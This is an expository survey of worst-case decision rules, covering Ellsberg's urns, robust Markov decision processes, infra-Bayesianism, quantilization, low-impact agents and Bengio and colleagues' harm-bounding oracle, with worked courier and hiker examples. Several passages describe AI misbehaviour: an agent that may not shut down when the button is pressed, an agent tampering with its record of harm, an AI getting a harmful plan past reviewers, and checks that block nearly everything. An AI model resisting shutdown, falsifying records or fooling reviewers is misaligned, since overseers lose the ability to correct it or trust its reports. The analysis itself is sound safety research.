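Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on the known urn. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn explains this, because black and red would both have to be less likely than one half. A range of probabilities can explain it. If the share of black balls could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the lowest expected payoff is $40 for either bet on the unknown urn and $50 for either bet on the known one.

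Their 1989 paper derives the rule from axioms. Four resemble axioms on Milnor's list: ordering, continuity, domination and convexity (which they call "uncertainty aversion"). The fifth, "certainty-independence", is a weak form of independence, under which mixing two plans with the same sure outcome never reverses their ranking. Mixing them with an outcome that varies between scenarios may reverse it, because such an outcome can act as a hedge. With the unknown urn, tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on red wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, which is $10 more than either bet alone.

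Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent meets these axioms exactly when it ranks plans by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all plans, its choices determine the set uniquely. Their axioms don't include Milnor's symmetry and column duplication, which express complete ignorance, so the set can be anything from a single distribution to all distributions.

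The proof builds C from the agent's choices. Comparisons between lotteries with known odds fix the utility function. Each plan is as good as some such lottery, whose utility becomes the plan's score. Certainty-independence implies that adding 1 to a plan's utility in every scenario adds 1 to its score, and that doubling every utility doubles the score. Uncertainty aversion implies that an even mixture of two plans scores at least the average of their scores. Any function with these properties is the lowest of a family of weighted averages whose weights are probabilities. Suppose the courier values a bet that pays 1 in bad weather at 0.05 and a bet that pays 1 in good weather at 0.8. Her range for the chance of bad weather is then 5 to 20 per cent.

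One can read C as a description of the agent's beliefs or as the list of distributions that might really hold. On the second reading, Gilboa and Schmeidler see their theorem as supporting Wald's criterion. Wald's "risk" was already an expected loss, so his worst case was the distribution with the highest expected loss among those that might hold. The courier's rule of choosing by the lowest value in a table is the special case in which every distribution gives one scenario probability 1.

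### The worst model at every step

In a robust Markov decision process, the modeller supplies a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state for each state s and action a. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in a paper of 2005, showed that under a condition on these sets one can still work backward from the last step. With r for the reward at each step, γ for the discount factor and V_0 = 0, the recursion is

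V_k(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V_{k−1}(s′)],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The recursion for the worst-state score takes the lowest value over disturbances at this point, and here an average stands inside the minimum. If P(s, a) contains every distribution over the states that could come next, the average collapses to its lowest term and the result is LaValle's worst-case total.

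Suppose the hiker on the ridge has one step left. If she camps, she stays on the ridge (worth 9) in calm weather or ends up in the gully (worth 1) in a storm. If she descends, she reaches the hut (6) in calm weather or the valley (5) in a storm. When the chance of a storm is between 5 and 20 per cent, the worst case for both plans is 20 per cent. Camping then has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 and descending has 5.8, so she camps. Under the worst-state score she descends, because the worst state she can reach is worth 5 if she descends and 1 if she camps.

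The sets usually come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes taking the observed frequency of each transition and allowing every probability within some distance of it. If the resulting set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true probabilities, the chosen plan has at least a 95 per cent chance of achieving its robust score or better. This guarantee applies to the average return, so a single run can still go badly.

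The condition on the sets is called rectangularity. In Iyengar's version, the worst distribution for each state-action pair can be chosen independently of the others. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) describes a later, weaker version that requires independence only between states. The actions in one state may then share an unknown quantity, such as the chance of a storm on the ridge. If the same unknown quantity appears in the transitions out of two different states, the set is not rectangular.

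Randomizing can help when several actions depend on the same unknown. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions governed by the same unknown. Always taking the same action guarantees nothing, but taking the first with probability √3 − 1 (about 73 per cent) guarantees a return of about 0.85. If the worst case is instead taken separately for each action, randomizing cannot help, because a mixture's worst case is the average of the separate worst cases.

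Without rectangularity, even scoring one fixed plan can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which a traveller moves among N towns on one-way roads and earns 1 at each visit to her home town. An adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into any town must also add up to 1. That condition links the choices at different towns and ensures that the traveller gets home every N steps or sooner on average. Her discounted reward never falls below 1/(1 − γ^N), and it reaches that value only if every return takes exactly N steps, which requires a round trip that visits each town once. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also reveal quickly whether such a trip exists, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. With a rectangular set, the adversary's problem separates into one choice per state and becomes an ordinary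 decision problem with the signs of the rewards reversed.

### Changing plans and refusing information

One of Grand-Clément's examples, adapted here to the courier, shows another difficulty with non-rectangular sets. A dispatcher will toss a fair coin to decide whether she gets a delivery or a free afternoon. The chance of rain, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. The delivery earns 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. On a free afternoon she can stay at home and earn 0, or sell umbrellas, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. The table gives the expected value of each plan before the toss.

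| Plan for a free afternoon | Certainly dry | Certainly wet | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell umbrellas | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss her own coin to decide | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Her best plan is to toss her own coin, because the umbrellas then exactly offset what rain would cost her on the delivery. But if she gets the free afternoon, the delivery no longer counts, and selling umbrellas half the time could lose 0.5 on average. Staying at home guarantees 0, so she drops her plan. If she can foresee this, her guarantee in the morning is 0 instead of 0.25.

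She also has a reason to refuse free information. If she must pack before the dispatcher's toss, she can toss her own coin to decide whether to pack the umbrellas, and keep the guarantee of 0.25. If someone offers to tell her the dispatcher's result before she packs, she should decline, and even give up as much as 0.25 to avoid hearing it. Hearing it would not harm her if she could bind herself to the original plan.

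A rectangular set removes both problems by treating rain on delivery days and rain on free afternoons as two separate unknowns. The worst case is then rain on the delivery and a dry free afternoon. Staying at home guarantees the courier 0 both before and after the dispatcher's toss. Tossing her own coin guarantees only −0.25 before the dispatcher's toss and −0.5 once she has the free afternoon, so she plans to stay at home and does. In general, with a rectangular set, the worst model for the steps after a state is the same whether the agent considers it in advance or on arrival, and the backward recursion depends on this. The courier's plan is consistent, but her guarantee is lower because she plans against a combination of weathers that she knows to be impossible.

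Planning against such combinations can make an agent very cautious. Suppose a hiker must cross twenty passes, and for each pass there is an independent 1 in 10 chance that the true storm probability is near the top of its estimated range. The chance that all twenty probabilities are near the top is 1 in 10^20, but the recursion scores her plans as if they were.

Picking the worst model afresh at every visit also removes the benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. It knows that one always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always leads to nothing, but not which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan that ignores the past chooses at random every time and guarantees about 2.37. A plan that chooses at random once, sees what happens and then always takes the rewarding action guarantees about 4.29. If the two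 actions could swap places between visits, the agent couldn't use the first result to predict the next, and the guarantee would fall back to 2.37.

### A prior over partly described worlds

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from AI safety research, combines a prior with worst cases. A hypothesis in the theory is a set of possible environments, and the agent judges each hypothesis by its worst member. It then averages the results using its prior:

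score(plan) = Σ w_i × (the lowest expected utility of the plan over environments in H_i),

where w_i is the prior weight of hypothesis H_i. Suppose the courier gives weight 0.9 to "the chance of bad weather is at most 10 per cent" and 0.1 to "the weather could do anything". The bridge scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, the road 6.43 and waiting 5. She takes the bridge, although one of her hypotheses allows certain disaster.

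At any one moment this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a particular set C. C contains every model made by taking one environment from each hypothesis and mixing them with the prior weights. For the courier, the chance of bad weather in these models ranges from 0 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19 per cent. At 19 per cent, the bridge is worth 8.1, as before.

Infra-Bayesian theory is meant to solve a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning, in which each hypothesis must describe a world completely. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning, gives some weight to every computable world and more to the simpler ones. But the method itself is not computable, so none of these worlds could contain an agent that used it. An agent with limited computing power would have to assume that its world is both simple and easy to simulate, but the real world is not easy to simulate. An infra-Bayesian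 agent only needs its world to have some regularities that are simple and easy to check. For example, if every second day is dry and the weather on the other days follows no pattern the agent can compute, a hypothesis can state that every second day is dry and make no claim about the rest.

Critics object that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from what usually happens. At worst, a person might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be absurd to choose plans by how they turn out in that case. Defenders reply that an agent can learn a hypothesis that limits the chance of a stroke and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. This seems a fair answer for an agent that has had time to learn, provided its prior includes a suitable hypothesis. It is less reassuring early on, when the agent has not yet learned the limit and may reject good plans.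 Critics also point out that an agent has not covered the real worst case if none of its hypotheses includes the true world.

Infra-Bayesian agents need not abandon their plans as the courier did, because they can update in a way that accounts for the branches that did not happen. On her free afternoon, the courier would still add the expected value of the delivery she might have had to each plan's score, for every possible chance of rain. The morning's table would then still apply, and she would toss her coin. However, she could no longer choose what to do that afternoon without considering what might have happened instead.

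### Random choices from a trusted distribution

An agent can also take the minimum over goals. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. An agent with one probability distribution and a set of utility functions can instead score a plan by its lowest expected utility under any of those functions. In infra-Bayesianism, such a set of utility functions is called an infrafunction.

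Infrafunctions can justify quantilization, a way of limiting how hard an AI system optimizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks the actions by a utility function U, keeps the best few per cent and picks one at random according to the trusted probabilities. An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to do this, because a random choice is optimal only if every action it might select is optimal. If such an agent could rewrite its own program, it would replace the random choice with the top-ranked action.

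Now suppose the agent believes that U contains errors and knows only that their average size, under the trusted distribution, is at most ε. Suppose also that there are 100 actions, equally likely under that distribution, that U runs from 1 to 100, and that ε is 2. The errors can then add up to 200, and in the worst case they all fall on actions the agent might take. If the agent always takes the top action, that action could be worth 100 − 200 = −100. If it picks at random from the top k actions, the errors lower the expected value by at most 200/k.

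| Actions kept (k) | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of U | 100 | 95.5 | 90.5 | 80.5 | 50.5 |
| Worst expected loss | 200 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Score | −100 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 48.5 |

The best policy is to keep the top 20 and pick at random, which is exactly what a quantilizer does. If ε were 0.5, the agent would keep the top 10. In general, a distribution μ over actions has the score

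E_μ[U] − ε × (the largest value of μ(a)/ν(a)),

where ν is the trusted distribution. The penalty depends on how much more likely the agent makes any action than the trusted distribution does, so an action that ν almost never produces carries a heavy penalty.

How cautious the agent should be depends on what it assumes about the errors. If it instead assumes a bound on their root-mean-square size, it should favour actions in proportion to how far U exceeds some threshold. If it assumes a bound on the largest error for any action, plain maximization over the actions that ν allows is best again, because no action with a high U can then be disastrous.

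This approach depends on the bound ε. Critics note that an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the bound holds, so most of the difficulty is in getting the bound. To measure how safe the trusted distribution is, one would have to sample from it many times, including its most dangerous actions. If the actions include building another AI system, such actions may make up most of the top few per cent, and the new system might not be a quantilizer.

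### Shutdown as the zero point

An earlier proposal for a low-impact AI system applies the same kind of minimum to a short list of utility functions, one of which the designers hope is right. If v stands for a utility function in the list V, the agent picks the plan that maximizes

min over v in V of E[v].

Comparing different utility functions in this way requires a common zero. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change how a utility function ranks plans, but subtracting 1,000 from one function would make it the lowest under every plan, and the agent would ignore the others. The proposal sets each function's expected value to 0 if the AI shuts down immediately. Shutting down then always scores 0, so the agent acts only if the expected value of every function in the list stays at or above 0. The functions' scales still matter, because a function whose value is hard to raise above 0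 will tend to be the lowest, and the agent will tend to spend most of its effort on raising it.

This safeguard can paralyze the agent. If the list contains both v and −v, any plan that raises the expected value of one lowers that of the other by the same amount. No plan can then score above 0, and the agent may do nothing but shut down. A list made long for safety is more likely to contain such a pair, or several functions that together have the same effect.

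The agent can learn which utility function is right without a prior over them. Suppose there are two candidates and three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value if v₁ is right | Value if v₂ is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 |

Without further information, the agent chooses the compromise, x₃, for a guaranteed 3. Suppose it first receives a signal that identifies the right function 75 per cent of the time, whichever function is right. Following the signal gives an expected 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either function, so the agent follows it. It would follow any signal that is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The signal changes the choice because the agent averages over the signal's errors instead of assuming that the signal is wrong. Arrow's complaint that no amount of observation would change the choice under Wald's rule therefore does not apply here.

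Learning conflicts with the agent's need to take account of what people already know. Without that knowledge, its guarantee could hold on average over many possible worlds while it sacrifices one set of values in the actual world. But the more the agent knows at the start, the less it can learn from a later signal about which utility function is right. Nobody has found a way to permit more learning without weakening the guarantee.

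To make the agent useful, the designers could add a main goal u with a small weight and have it maximize ε × E[u] plus the minimum above. If someone presses a shutdown button, the agent should treat that as evidence that u is wrong and act more conservatively. It might not shut down, though. While pursuing u it may have lowered the expected value of some v below 0, and once it gives up on u, its best move could be to repair that loss. A smaller ε limits the loss but doesn't remove the motive, so an agent that someone has just told to stop may have one more thing it wants to do. (The same minimum can give the agent a reason to control what other people do.)

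### Bounds on the probability of harm

A minimum over models can also serve as a check on another agent's plans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a separate program could block an AI agent's action when the true chance of harm is unknown. They compare this to consulting a committee in which one unidentified member has the right theory. Averaging the members' estimates of harm fails if the right member is in a minority. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but one member with a far-fetched theory could then veto everything. They therefore take the highest estimate among theories that fit the data reasonably well.

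For independent observations from a fixed source, the program gives each theory a posterior probability, which measures how plausible the theory is after the data, and picks the theory for which

posterior probability × predicted chance of harm

is highest. Once there is enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance that this theory predicts. The reason is short. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior of all. Any theory that beats it on the product must therefore do so by predicting more harm. The result requires that the list of theories be countable and include the true one with a prior above zero. It gives no general figure for how much data is enough.

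An agent's own actions change what it observes, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior. The program ranks the theories by posterior and keeps on a list each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step, and the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory on the list is at least the true chance.

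For example, four theories might have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and give chances of harm of 1, 2, 50 and 90 per cent respectively.

| α | Theories kept | Highest predicted chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 90% |

The ordinary weighted average is 7 per cent. With α at 0.1, the estimate that was meant to be cautious is lower than that, because the program has discarded both alarming theories. The guarantee needs a much smaller α. If the true theory had a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designers wanted 95 per cent confidence, α would have to be below 0.00005, and many theories might qualify. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so the designers can't be sure that a given α is small enough.

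Bengio and colleagues tested the checks on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A reward above a set threshold counted as an explosion and ended the run, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. When α was close to 0, the check blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the check blocked little. At middling values, it did about as well as a check based on the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The threshold for blocking also matters, because small risks add up over many steps. If an agent takes an action with a 10 per cent chance of harm at each of 25 steps, it has a 93 per cent chance of coming to harm, even if every estimate is exact.

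They list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from something harmless that nobody has tried. They consider a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour one plausible remedy, citing Cohen and Hutter (2020).

The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the record shows harm" make the same predictions until the record is first wrong, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay on the list. If the "harm has occurred" theory counts tampering as harm, the check could block the first attempt to tamper.

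### Reasons for assuming the worst

Writers on AI safety assume the worst for several reasons, and only some of them support taking a minimum. The clearest one that does is that an opponent may be searching for weaknesses. If a capable AI system is trying to get a harmful plan past ten human reviewers, it will look for a plan that fools them, even if only a tiny fraction would. The minimum over its possible moves is then close to a forecast of what will happen.

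Worst-case assumptions also make methods more general. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. The assumption is therefore useful even when an eavesdropper is unlikely.

Other arguments sound like worst-case reasoning but depend on probabilities. Someone may expect a training process to produce a dangerous system because most of the systems it could produce are dangerous. The process doesn't select the worst one, and if half the possible systems were safe, the chance of a safe result would be about half. Similarly, a project may have a hundred ways to fail, each with a 0.5 per cent chance. None deserves much worry alone, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 39 per cent. A planner may also lean towards pessimism to correct for people's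 tendency to be too optimistic about their plans.

A researcher deciding what to work on has a different reason to look at bad scenarios. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety work accumulates. A little extra work then raises the chance most when it is 50 per cent, by about 25 times as much as when it is 1 or 99 per cent. So someone who thinks success is likely should concentrate on worlds that are worse than expected, and someone who thinks failure is likely should concentrate on better ones.

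Assuming the worst can also make a problem impossible to solve. No learning method predicts well in every conceivable environment, so machine-learning researchers cannot guarantee good predictions in the worst case. But low regret in the worst case is often achievable, because the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best of a given set of alternatives.

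## Counterexamples and proposed repairs

The worst-state score depends only on the worst state a plan can reach and ignores everything else the plan might lead to. In most of the counterexamples, the choice between plans should have depended on what the score ignores.

### Ties caused by unlikely disasters

Suppose a meteorite could strike the courier wherever she is, with a chance of one in a billion, and leave her in a state worth −10. The bridge, the road, the depot and any other plan now all score −10, because the score ignores how unlikely the meteorite is. If her software breaks ties by list order, she follows whichever plan is listed first. More careful modelling makes the problem worse, because a longer list of disturbances is more likely to include one that no plan can avoid.

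*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses a version of this problem for people who hold that some duties, such as the duty not to kill, are absolute. If killing is infinitely bad, multiplying that badness by any nonzero probability still gives infinity. An act with a tiny chance of killing therefore ranks the same as one that is certain to kill.

One way to break the tie is to choose the plan with the smallest chance of reaching the worst state. But if that chance is 1 in a billion on the road and 1.1 in a billion on the bridge, the courier must take the road, however good the far side of the bridge is. Barrington quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who says that people who follow such a rule would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

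Leximin breaks ties without using probabilities. It compares the worst outcomes of two plans, then the next worst if those are equal, and so on. With the meteorite as a third scenario alongside good and bad weather, the bridge's final values from worst to best are −10, 0 and 10, the road's are −10, 4 and 7, and the depot's are −10, 5 and 5. Under leximin she still waits at the depot, because adding a disaster that is equally bad for every plan never changes a leximin choice.

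Leximin only helps when the plans' worst outcomes are exactly equal. If the meteorite did even slightly less harm on the road, she would take the road whatever the weather, as she did when an earthquake was on her list. Leximin also depends on how the modeller counts scenarios. Plans worth (0, 8) and (8, 0) tie, but if the modeller splits the first scenario into rain and snow, they become (0, 0, 8) and (8, 8, 0), and the second plan wins. Such a split never changes the ranking under plain maxmin, which therefore satisfies Milnor's column duplication condition. Leximin suits problems with a natural list of scenarios and a worst outcome that is equally bad under every plan, but it is a poor choice when the division into scenarios is arbitrary.

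### When disaster is no longer avoidable for sure

A robot hanging from a ledge can climb a rope or let go. If it climbs, it reaches a state worth 5 unless the rope breaks, in which case the robot falls to a state worth −10. If it lets go, it is certain to fall to that state. Both plans score −10, even if only one rope in a million breaks.

Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, studied the problem in games where two players take turns to choose the next state. By the usual definition, a good strategy wins from every state where Player 1 can force a win, and all strategies count as equally good from every other state. In his smallest example, Player 1 wants to visit one state infinitely often but can never force this, so continuing to try and giving up count as equally good. Faella objects on practical grounds that the "opponent" often stands for things that may turn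 out to be random or even helpful, and that the model may allow it moves that no real opponent has.

He recommends ruling out dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the opponent does, and sometimes does better. He proves that a strategy is undominated exactly when it forces a win whenever the play so far allows that, and otherwise keeps a win possible with the opponent's help whenever that can be done.

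These properties are enough for the following reason. Suppose a strategy has both but loses to some opponent that a rival strategy beats. When the two strategies first make different moves, Player 1 cannot be able to force a win, or the first strategy would have done so. Player 1 can still win with the opponent's help, since the rival did win. So there is another possible opponent who helps after the first strategy's move and obstructs after the rival's. The first strategy beats this opponent and the rival loses, so the rival does not dominate the first strategy.

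*FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) implements the idea as a planner. From each state, it follows a plan that guarantees the goal if one exists, and otherwise a plan that could reach the goal, so the robot on the ledge climbs. The repair does not put the problem in a harder complexity class, since finding guaranteed plans and finding best-effort plans are both EXPTIME-complete (in the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem description). If no outcome of any plan reaches the goal, the policy can do anything, so a robot certain to fall gets no guidance on how to land. Graded state values can provide that guidance by scoring a soft landing at −3 and a hard one at −10.

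Dominance should only choose among plans that already tie on the worst case, because a plan worth −10 or 10 is undominated even when another plan guarantees 5. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) similarly notes that, in games where the player also incurs penalties on the way to a goal, undominated strategies can be too optimistic and strategies that guarantee the goal can be dominated. It therefore looks for strategies that are undominated and also guarantee the goal wherever possible. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) distinguishes best-effort methods, which are meant to improve the odds in a friendly environment, from robust methods, which are meant to do as well as possible in the worst one.

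### After one bad event

A score that also counts past states can produce the same indifference even when the dangers ahead are avoidable. If the courier has already passed through a state worth 0, her lowest value stays 0 whether a later state is worth 0, 3 or 10.

Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) encountered this flaw in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, where robots must reach a goal while keeping the largest single cost on the way as low as possible. They average that largest cost over random outcomes instead of taking the worst case over disturbances, but the flaw is the same. Once a robot has made a move with a cost of 30, further moves with costs of 30 or less do not raise the maximum. If every route to the goal includes a move with a cost of 40, the robot scores best by circling forever.

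The first proposed repair is a time limit with a large penalty for missing it. In a test on a grid, most cells cost 20, and the robot had to pass through one of two gateways, which cost 90 and 30. The penalty for not reaching the goal within 200 steps was 1,000,000. The robot chose the lower-cost gateway and reached the goal, but in the published run it enters that gateway five times. Some of this may be bad luck, since the robot has a 10 per cent chance of slipping into each unintended neighbouring cell. Still, the score did not penalise extra steps within the time limit. The next repair adds a second objective, which is to choose the lowest total cost among plans that tie, or nearly tie, on the largest cost. This discourages loops because every step adds to the total.

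A simpler repair for a worst-case planner is to ignore past values. S_n already does this if the agent recalculates it from each new state. This is safe because a low past value, like the current state's value in the backward recursion, can create ties between plans but cannot reverse their order. Ignoring the past can lead to the wrong choice when the planner averages the highest cost over possible outcomes. Suppose one route has a highest cost of 30 for certain, and another has a highest cost of 10 or 40 with equal probability. A robot with no past costs prefers the second route, which averages 25. If the robot has already incurred a cost of 30, its highest cost overall will be 30 on the first route and will average 35 on the second, so it should take the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore include the highest cost so far in the state.

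### Plans that are never worse and sometimes better

Under worst-case scoring, a plan that yields 5 or 9 ties with one that yields 5 for certain, although an agent should prefer the first. A small change to the rule fixes this. Among the plans with the best worst case, the agent should pick one that no other plan dominates. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) formalizes this as a "Pareto optimal" robust solution, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one.

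Grand-Clément shows that, with a finite list of possible models, some policy with the best worst case is always undominated, though others may not be. Among the policies with the best worst case, any with the highest total value over all the models is undominated. A policy that did at least as well in every model and better in one would also have the best worst case and a higher total, which is a contradiction. For the two plans above, the totals are 14 and 10.

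*Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) tested this kind of repair on a facility location problem in which some decisions are made after the uncertainty resolves. Undominated solutions did significantly better than ordinary robust ones outside the worst case.

Breaking ties by dominance requires comparing plans scenario by scenario, and the reachable sets do not record which outcome occurs in which scenario. Suppose one plan reaches 9 in sunshine and 5 in rain, while another reaches 5 in sunshine and 7 in rain. Neither dominates the other, although the first looks better if we see only the sets {5, 9} and {5, 7}. Dominance also becomes less useful as the list of scenarios grows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that if the list includes every computable environment, every policy is undominated, because for any policy, however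 foolish, some environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes its rivals. The tie-break therefore does not help an agent that considers every conceivable disturbance.

### Doing nothing

In the original table, the courier waits at the depot on a day with a 1 per cent chance of bad weather. The maxmin rule often favours inaction because an agent that stays where it is can reach only a few states, while each action adds ways for things to go wrong. The rule also leaves out the gains the agent misses by waiting, since it counts only the worst reachable state. Robots that stop dead in crowds are a physical example.

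Other criteria do count missed gains. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) compares maxmin with minimax regret and with a rule that divides each result by the best result available in the same scenario. In good weather, the ratios are 10/10 for the bridge, 7/10 for the road and 5/10 for waiting. In bad weather, they are 0, 4/5 and 5/5. The courier takes the road because its lowest ratio is 0.7, compared with 0 for the bridge and 0.5 for waiting. She makes the same choice under minimax regret. The ratio rule needs values with a true zero and makes little sense when some are negative.

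If waiting does harm, the better repair is to put the harm in the model. For example, if a parcel spoils on the third day, the depot has a low value that day, and a horizon of three days or more will include it. If waiting is harmless but useless, the modeller can give a low value to the state "deadline passed, parcel undelivered", or use a reach-avoid score with delivery as the goal. Neither remedy helps if every route to the goal has a tiny chance of disaster and waiting has none. In that case, the agent needs a way to discount unlikely states.

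### Ignoring improbable states

The simplest repair is to ignore states below a probability threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the courier would ignore the meteorite but still consider a 1 per cent chance of bad weather.

The outcomes she ignores then depend on how finely the modeller describes the states. Suppose the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and a collapse is worth −10. If the collapse is a single state, its probability is above the threshold and the bridge scores −10. If the modeller also records which of 100 equally likely places the parcel lands in, the collapse becomes 100 states, each with a probability of 0.01 per cent. All of them fall below the threshold, so the bridge scores as if it could not collapse.

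In an example from Barrington, the problem can't be blamed on a silly choice of description, because both descriptions are right. Two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray, and both ignore states with a probability below 0.3 per cent. If the first missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. If the second does, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people in them, and each building has a 0.2 per cent chance of being hit. The threshold forbids the first test but permits the second, because the chance of hitting either building is small enough to ignore.

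Lowering the threshold for finer descriptions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bridge's chance of collapse is just under the threshold, so the courier may cross. Someone then offers her one of several thousand different prizes, chosen at random, if she arrives safely. Every safe arrival with a different prize is now a separate state below the threshold, so she is ignoring everything that could happen. If she lowers the threshold enough to count the safe arrivals, she must count the collapse too, and she may no longer cross, even though the prizes don't make the bridge more likely to collapse.

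The errors can also accumulate. *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion* (Barrington, 2022) describes a million states that each fall just below the threshold but together make disaster nearly certain, and the agent ignores them all. Ignoring even one state is a problem, because neither its probability nor its badness then affects the agent's choice. Barrington imagines a doctor who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 and is therefore indifferent between a vaccine that kills 1 patient in 100 million and one that kills 1 in a million.

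Pruss (2022) considers a lottery that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 up to some huge N. Every outcome is improbable, so a threshold that excludes improbable outcomes leaves nothing to evaluate. He then considers capping the total probability that the agent may ignore, but objects that this doesn't settle which outcomes to drop. A cautious planner could settle it by always dropping the worst ones first. If the cap is 1 per cent, the score is the lowest value left after removing the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, which is close to what banks call value at risk. Splitting the collapse into 100 pieces no longer matters, because the cap applies to their total probability. But if the collapse has exactly a 1 per cent chance, it is ignored entirely, whether it is worth −10 or −10 million.

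### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk keeps the worst outcomes and averages them. The agent chooses a share, such as 5 per cent, and scores each plan by its average value over the worst 5 per cent of cases. With a 1 per cent chance of bad weather, and each plan scored on its final state, the courier gets:

| Share averaged | Bridge | Road | Wait | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
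| 1% | 0 | 4 | 5 | Wait |
| 2% | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Road |
| 5% | 8 | 6.4 | 5 | Bridge |

If she averages over the worst 5 per cent of cases, bad weather makes up a fifth of them, so the bridge is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. At 100 per cent, the score is the ordinary expected value. If she scores each path by its lowest value, the bridge doesn't win at any percentage, because the path to it passes through a state worth 6, which removes its advantage.

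Averaging the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, because it gives the same number as taking the lowest expected value over all distributions that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the forecast does. A courier whose forecast gives a 1 per cent chance of bad weather therefore plans for a 20 per cent chance.

This repair deals with unlikely disasters better than the others that use probabilities. The meteorite changes each score in the table by less than 0.00001, and splitting a collapse into 100 equally bad states doesn't change them at all. But the courier now needs a probability for everything in the tail, where data are scarcest, and values that she can meaningfully average.

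Scoring plans by their worst 5 per cent of cases also gives the robot on the ledge no reason to climb if the rope is bad enough. Suppose climbing fails half the time and letting go always fails. The worst 5 per cent of cases are all falls under both plans, so the robot is again indifferent between them. Breaking ties by dominance or by expected value makes it climb.

An agent that averages over the same worst share of cases at every step can also change its mind. Suppose the share is 10 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent will have to choose between a certain 5 and a gamble worth 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. In the other 90 per cent of cases it gets 10 whatever it planned. Beforehand, the worst 10 per cent of cases are those in which it must choose, so the gamble scores 8.1 and the certain outcome 5. If it then has to choose and averages the worst 10 per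 cent again, the gamble scores 0 and it takes the 5. To stick to its plan, the agent must remember that its first calculation already excluded the best 90 per cent of cases, and average over all the cases that remain.

### Errors in the state values

Noisy estimates of the state values favour plans that can reach few states, as they do in deep searches. The size of this bias depends on the errors in the estimates.

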